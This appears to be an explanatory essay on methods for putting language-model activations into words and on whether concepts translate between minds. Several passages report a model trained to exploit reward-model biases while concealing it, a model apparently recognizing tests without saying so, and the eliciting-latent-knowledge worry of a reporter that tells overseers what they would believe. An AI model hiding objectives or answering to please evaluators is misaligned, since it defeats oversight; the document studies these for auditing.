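Describing an activation in words is another kind of translation, from a model's activation space into ordinary language, the one format that both people and language models can already read. Methods differ in how much they can express, from a single yes or no to several paragraphs.

The same example can illustrate all of them. A language model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and continues with "8". Presumably it first identifies the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. Suppose researchers record an activation vector from a middle layer just before the answer.

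### Probes and lenses

A probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance. For example, a probe trained to distinguish texts about spiders from other texts would give only the probability that the new vector came from a text about spiders. Testing for another property requires new labelled examples, and a probe can't reveal anything the researcher didn't think to test for.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It tests every token in the vocabulary at once by applying the model's output vectors, the rows of a matrix W_U, to an earlier layer's activations. The model normally uses these vectors to score each token from the final activations. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that the method assumes the earlier layer arranges its content in the same way as the final layer.

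The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between the layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it with the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector for the same token or a later one. Each entry of the matrix gives the change in one entry of the final vector when one entry of the earlier vector changes slightly. In a single text, this depends on what the model happens to be doing with the content. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over token positions in 1,000 texts, which leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model say something. The reading is

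lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual final rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

For example, suppose the output matrix has the row (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "ant", but a middle layer represents spiders with its second unit. If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens turns the middle-layer vector (0.2, 3) into scores of 0.2 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". If the later layers swap the two entries on average, J_ℓ h_ℓ is (3, 0.2), and "spider" correctly gets the higher score.

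When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the sentence about legs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. In general, the first third or so of the layers gave mostly noise, and the last few gave the token the model was about to produce. The lens can name only concepts that have their own token, which rules out most phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer expressions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them, such as how it got from "webs" to "spider".

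The lens may not work equally well in every model. One attempt to replicate the results on GPT-2 failed, but Murphy and Brostow obtained word vectors that could steer many other open models.

### Labels for dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder splits the vector into a few active features but doesn't name them. To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. A feature that responds to passages about tarantulas, cobwebs and arachnophobia might be labeled "spiders". The vector can then be described as a list of labels, each with its feature's strength.

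The usual test of a label is whether it predicts when the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can pass this test by naming something that often occurs with what the feature represents. For example, the labels "spiders" and "webs" would predict almost the same activity in most texts. The sentence about legs mentions webs, so the feature shows that the model has inferred something only if "spiders" is the correct label.

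### Language models as readers

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses a language model to put a recorded activation vector into words. The researcher writes a separate prompt, such as "The name of the animal is", with a placeholder, and replaces the placeholder's activation with the recorded vector. The model then continues the text. This needs no training if the same model produced the vector.

Pan and colleagues improved on this with LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. For instance, if the model under study has been told to talk like a pirate, the trained model has to describe its tone from the activations alone. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the training to about a million examples. These included questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and the task of predicting the words before or after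 the recorded activations.

To insert a recorded vector v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The factor ‖h‖ / ‖v‖ gives the added vector the same length as h, so vectors from different layers have comparable effects. A researcher can then ask any question, such as "Which animal is this about?"

Such a question also gives the oracle a hint. If the question includes the word "animal", the oracle may name a plausible animal regardless of what the vector contains.

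### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor, which has no layers beyond the one under study, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
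3. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so both copies first train on Claude's summaries of the texts that produced the vectors, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. In three Claude models, the reconstructions eventually explained 60–80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code.

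Because the descriptions don't answer a specific question, they can reveal things few people would think to ask an oracle about, such as whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

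The method takes a lot of computation. For one model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. But *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained autoencoder works almost as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on.

The table compares the methods on the spider sentence. Only the Jacobian lens reading comes from an experiment. The other entries illustrate the kind of output each method produces.

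| Method | Output | Reading of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Answer to one fixed question | Spider: 95% |
| Jacobian lens | Ranking of single tokens | "spider" |
| Labelled features | List of labels with strengths | "Spiders", "anatomy", "a number comes next" |
| Activation oracle | Answer to any question | "The animal is a spider." |
| Natural language autoencoder | Several short passages | "A factual sentence about a spider's body, which a number will complete" |

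### Whether the reader is guessing

Anyone who sees the sentence about webs can answer "spider" without inspecting the model. An oracle might do the same by recovering the sentence from the activations and then using its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could explain earlier results. They use "privileged information" to mean information that one can get only by looking inside the model.

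Li and colleagues began with factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, a reader trained on LatentQA was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model also reached 64% when given only the input text and the question, without any activations. For Ministral 8B, the model given only text was right 68% of the time, more than either method. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answers based on this reconstructed text were about as accurate as the LatentQA reader's on most kinds of question.

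To find out whose knowledge the readers were using, they fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people and recorded activations for prompts about those people. In one version, the facts matched the names; for example, someone with a Spanish name came from a Spanish-speaking country. A second version shuffled the same facts between people, and a third used made-up names and facts. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin with Llama.

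| Facts | Text alone | LatentQA reader | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader did well only when it could guess the country from the name. In the reverse test, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the reader but not to the model under study. The reader then gave answers that matched those facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the model's activations couldn't have contained them.

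### Tests with the answer missing from the text

A convincing test needs an answer that the model under study has learned but that the reader can't get from the text or its own training. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play a guessing game. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle was trained only on the original model, before this fine-tuning. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting the models' internals.

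They also repeated the test with shuffled biographies. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for readers without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These figures are low, but they show that a reader can obtain some information present only in the other model. The failures Li and colleagues found may therefore have come partly from narrow training.

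The oracles also answer when they lack the information, and the wording of these answers doesn't set them apart. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the question helps identify reliable answers. On a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers per case and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

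Bauer and colleagues also changed the training to make guessing from the text harder. A language model splits a passage of written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle must answer the question from activations recorded during the first part. This reduced vague and false answers. But further training on particular tasks never made the oracles better than linear probes, so a probe may still be the better tool for someone with a single question and enough labelled examples.

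Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model holds but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. If it had only recovered the text from the descriptions, it should have been no more accurate than with the original. But the text did contain the evidence, and Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone. The benefit therefore depends on how well the model can report the information it holds.

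In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder gained no reliable advantage.

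This test doesn't fully answer the objection. The verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model, so it had its own knowledge of the invented study and could have mentioned the study even if the activation it was describing didn't represent it. An auditor may not mind, since that knowledge came from the suspect model.

### Accurate vectors from false descriptions

The reconstruction step does not guarantee that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text were implausible.

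The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for the reconstructor. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the end of the text, reached 67%. False claims can also follow a pattern. If the verbalizer always called recipes "texts about dogs", the reconstructor could learn to map that description to the activations for recipes.

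Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can identify a vector without explaining it, much as a postcode identifies a street without describing its houses.

Even with ordinary training, the descriptions contain many false statements. In the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes. Bazzani and Mossing made the claims more accurate by rewarding factual accuracy during a short final stage of training, but rewarding it throughout training made the descriptions vague.

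Descriptions of a model's activations can be checked against the text when they make claims about the text, but not when they make claims about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized when its safety or abilities were being tested. On 10 of 16 tests, descriptions of its activations indicated that it did in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 tests the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that a vector representing "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way, so the result doesn't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

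### Decoding, use and completeness

A reading can support three claims: that the vector contains some content, that the model uses this content, and that the reading covers everything important. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others.

A probe that finds "spider" in the vector shows only that the content can be decoded. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an equally strong "ant" component and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

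Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". The model therefore seems to have used the concept before it had computed the answer, which makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer.

Much of what a probe detects may have little influence on the output. Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes for the intermediate concepts in 90 prompts. They split each probe's direction into a combination of the Jacobian lens's word vectors, which accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-vector part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the word-vector part fixed.

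A model may also use the same content in one task but not in another. While Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, it labeled the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish.

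The claim that the lens's readings are complete has the least support. A few of the lens's word vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the question required them. The model must have represented the width in some form that the lens missed, so a word missing from a reading doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

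Natural language autoencoders capture more of the variance but can still miss important steps in a model's reasoning. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, had models answer about 900 competition math problems without writing out any working, then checked whether the descriptions mentioned sensible methods and intermediate results. Their answer for open models was "possibly, but definitely not reliably". They suspected that the reconstructions were too coarse to preserve such details.

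Longer training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became less informative about mathematical methods and the periods of books after the first 100 rounds of reinforcement, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Training rewards whatever helps rebuild the vector, which may not be what a person wants to know.

The descriptions also don't usually explain why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools for reading activations help to predict if an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the edited feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

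## Whether every concept can be translated between minds

A description of an activation can only be accurate if there are words for what the activation represents. One system may have a concept that another lacks, or a translation may exist but be too long for anyone to find or use.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth has made the best-known case that concepts should translate between minds. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but only a few summary facts about them, such as the temperature and pressure, make much difference to anything across the room. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that for most of the physical world, the information about a system that is relevant far away fits into a short summary, and that people's high-level concepts are such summaries. If so, very different learning systems should arrive at similar concepts.

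*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research, distinguishes between the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions and a particular mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Agreement between today's networks is only partial evidence for the hypothesis, because most of them learn from photographs and text that people made.

### Two conditions and a theorem

The mathematical account has since produced a theorem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers rather than observes. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

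- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, the first observation contains no further information about the second.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. It can be estimated from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion provide almost no further information about those in a distant one.

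According to the theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's if Alice's is redundant and Bob's mediates. This is because, when Bob's variable is fixed, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But redundancy makes these two quantities always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has a single value for each value of Bob's.

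No weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his variable, since anyone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both agents' variables are natural, each determines the other.

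Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 tosses. Suppose Bob's variable is the bias, which mediates exactly, and Alice's is whether the first batch has more heads or more tails. The second batch usually has the same majority, but it may not if the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch lacks 0.058 bits of information about Alice's variable.

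A rough calculation gives the same figure. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only for biases between 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6% of cases, and about 1 bit is missing in each. With errors ε_med and ε_red in the two conditions, the theorem becomes

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable when Bob's is known. Bob can therefore nearly always tell Alice which side had the majority.

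Alice can't translate in the other direction, because a majority of heads could come from a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. Her variable is also too coarse to mediate between the two batches, because even among coins that favour heads, 900 heads in one batch still predict about 900 in the other. The bias to five decimal places would be too fine, since neither batch reveals it. The bias rounded to the nearest tenth somewhat violates both conditions.

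### Concepts that fail the conditions

Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each yes or no with equal probability, and agree 90% of the time. Neither one reveals anything about the other with certainty, so only a constant is fully redundant, and a constant doesn't mediate between them. X₁ itself satisfies mediation, but misses redundancy by 0.47 bits. The bound is then 0.94 bits for a variable that contains only 1 bit, so it guarantees almost nothing.

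Everyday concepts often meet these conditions less well than the coin does. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bike, which they say can be told from any small patch of a picture, but a patch of black tyre doesn't show that the frame is red. Colour doesn't fully mediate between patches either, because even when the colour is known, a shaded patch makes it more likely that the next one is shaded too. One could add the lighting to the variable and leave out the tyres, but someone has to choose these changes. It isn't even clear which observations a concept such as justice should make independent.

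The theorem also assumes that the agents share their observations and divide them up the same way. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see without instruments, so an unaided person may not have a variable that determines a bee's concept of them. Goals may matter too. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, a published conversation with Wentworth, Soto (2024) raises this objection with the example of pressure, which is a good summary of a gas for someone inflating a tyre but not for someone who needs to follow one molecule.

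Even a guaranteed translation may be impractical. The theorem limits how much information is missing, but not how much work it takes to compute one variable from another. That work can be enormous, as when decrypting a text without the key.

Chess provides a test because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself, without human examples. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could still read many human chess concepts from its activations, which supports Wentworth's hypothesis. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found more mixed results in another strong chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. They interpret this as a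 drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers could also be dropping facts that no longer affect the choice of move.

### The diamond in the vault

The problem becomes more serious if people rely on a system that has information they can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that controls the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's view and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the plan looks good.

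A plan might look good because it swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train it is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

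Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, finds the predictor's information about the diamond and converts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Case | Used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
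| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens with a photograph of it | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief replaces it with a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

If people mislabel any training case, the human simulator even has the advantage, because it copies their mistakes.

A direct translation can be simple if the predictor records what is at every point in space, while people think only of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The reporter just has to find the diamond and check which description fits its location. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, finding a diamond may require a very long set of rules. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about predictors whose workings don't resemble human abstractions at any level.

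They considered a series of remedies and looked for a counterexample to each:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Have one person plan tampering that would fool others, and train on the planner's answers | A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts passes, then misses tricks that no person understands |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more science first | Training a network may discover things more cheaply than science can explain them |
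| Have people adopt the best predictive model that training can find | That model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalize complex reporters, since a simulator needs a whole model of human thinking | With a large enough predictor, the translation is more complex still |
| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating a person may be faster if the training cases are easy to reason about |
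| Penalize reporters that rely on late steps of the prediction | What a person will believe may be settled before what really happens |
| Favour reporters that work with only one predictor | A simulator can check that it has the right predictor and give nonsense answers otherwise |
| Check answers for consistency across many cases | A reporter can learn to give answers that look consistent to people |

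The sixth proposal fails if, for example, a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond for ever and then decides whether to steal it. As soon as the camera is rigged, even before any theft, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe.

A counterexample in this exercise only has to be possible, so the list shows that none of these methods rules out a human simulator, not that ordinary training would produce one. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

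### Later work on hidden knowledge

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't directly grade its answers about it. The system might report its own best estimate, or give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training could still produce one most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine the system's internal workings.

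In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations that behaves like truth, without using labels for which statements were true. They relied mainly on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But people also tend not to believe both a statement and its negation, so a probe could meet this condition by finding what a person would believe.

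*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that it learns how its answers should depend on the evaluator. Users would then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern beyond any evaluator used in training, much as the vault's reporter has to extend its answers beyond the cases people can judge.

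Using an activation oracle to guess another model's secret word is an easier version of the problem, because the researchers know the word and can check the oracle's answer. They can't check answers this way when the model has learned something that no person knows.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People could try to learn a machine's concepts instead of making it use human ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with four current or former world chess champions.

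They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along its preferred continuation, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

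while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible, so that v used few units. For example, suppose the preferred line has activations (3, 1) and (5, 2), and the worse line (1, 1) and (2, 4). The vector (1, 0) gives scores of 3 and 5 for the first line and 1 and 2 for the second. Such a vector might represent something the plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things the plan avoids.

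Many of these vectors described a single position or something people already knew, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether another player could learn the concept:

1. Find other positions in which the same vector distinguishes AlphaZero's plan from a worse one.
2. Choose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in less than 20% of them.
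3. Train this student on some of the positions, and test it on the rest.

This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students learned more from a concept's own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general skill.

The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran both AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions of activity from each collection. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than an equal number from human games, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. The test measures what appears in people's games, which isn't quite the same as what people know, because a grandmaster might understand an idea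 but rarely get to use it.

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles on their own, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
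| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

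Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for this mix of gains and losses, because scores can only change by whole puzzles. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

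The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or only that AlphaZero tends to choose moves that look unnatural. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate the two explanations. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since each round had only about four per concept.

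The study is therefore modest evidence that people can learn from a machine's concepts through examples, even when nobody can put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Chess is also a favourable case, because both players see the whole board and follow the same rules. Since the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned, their scores don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn.
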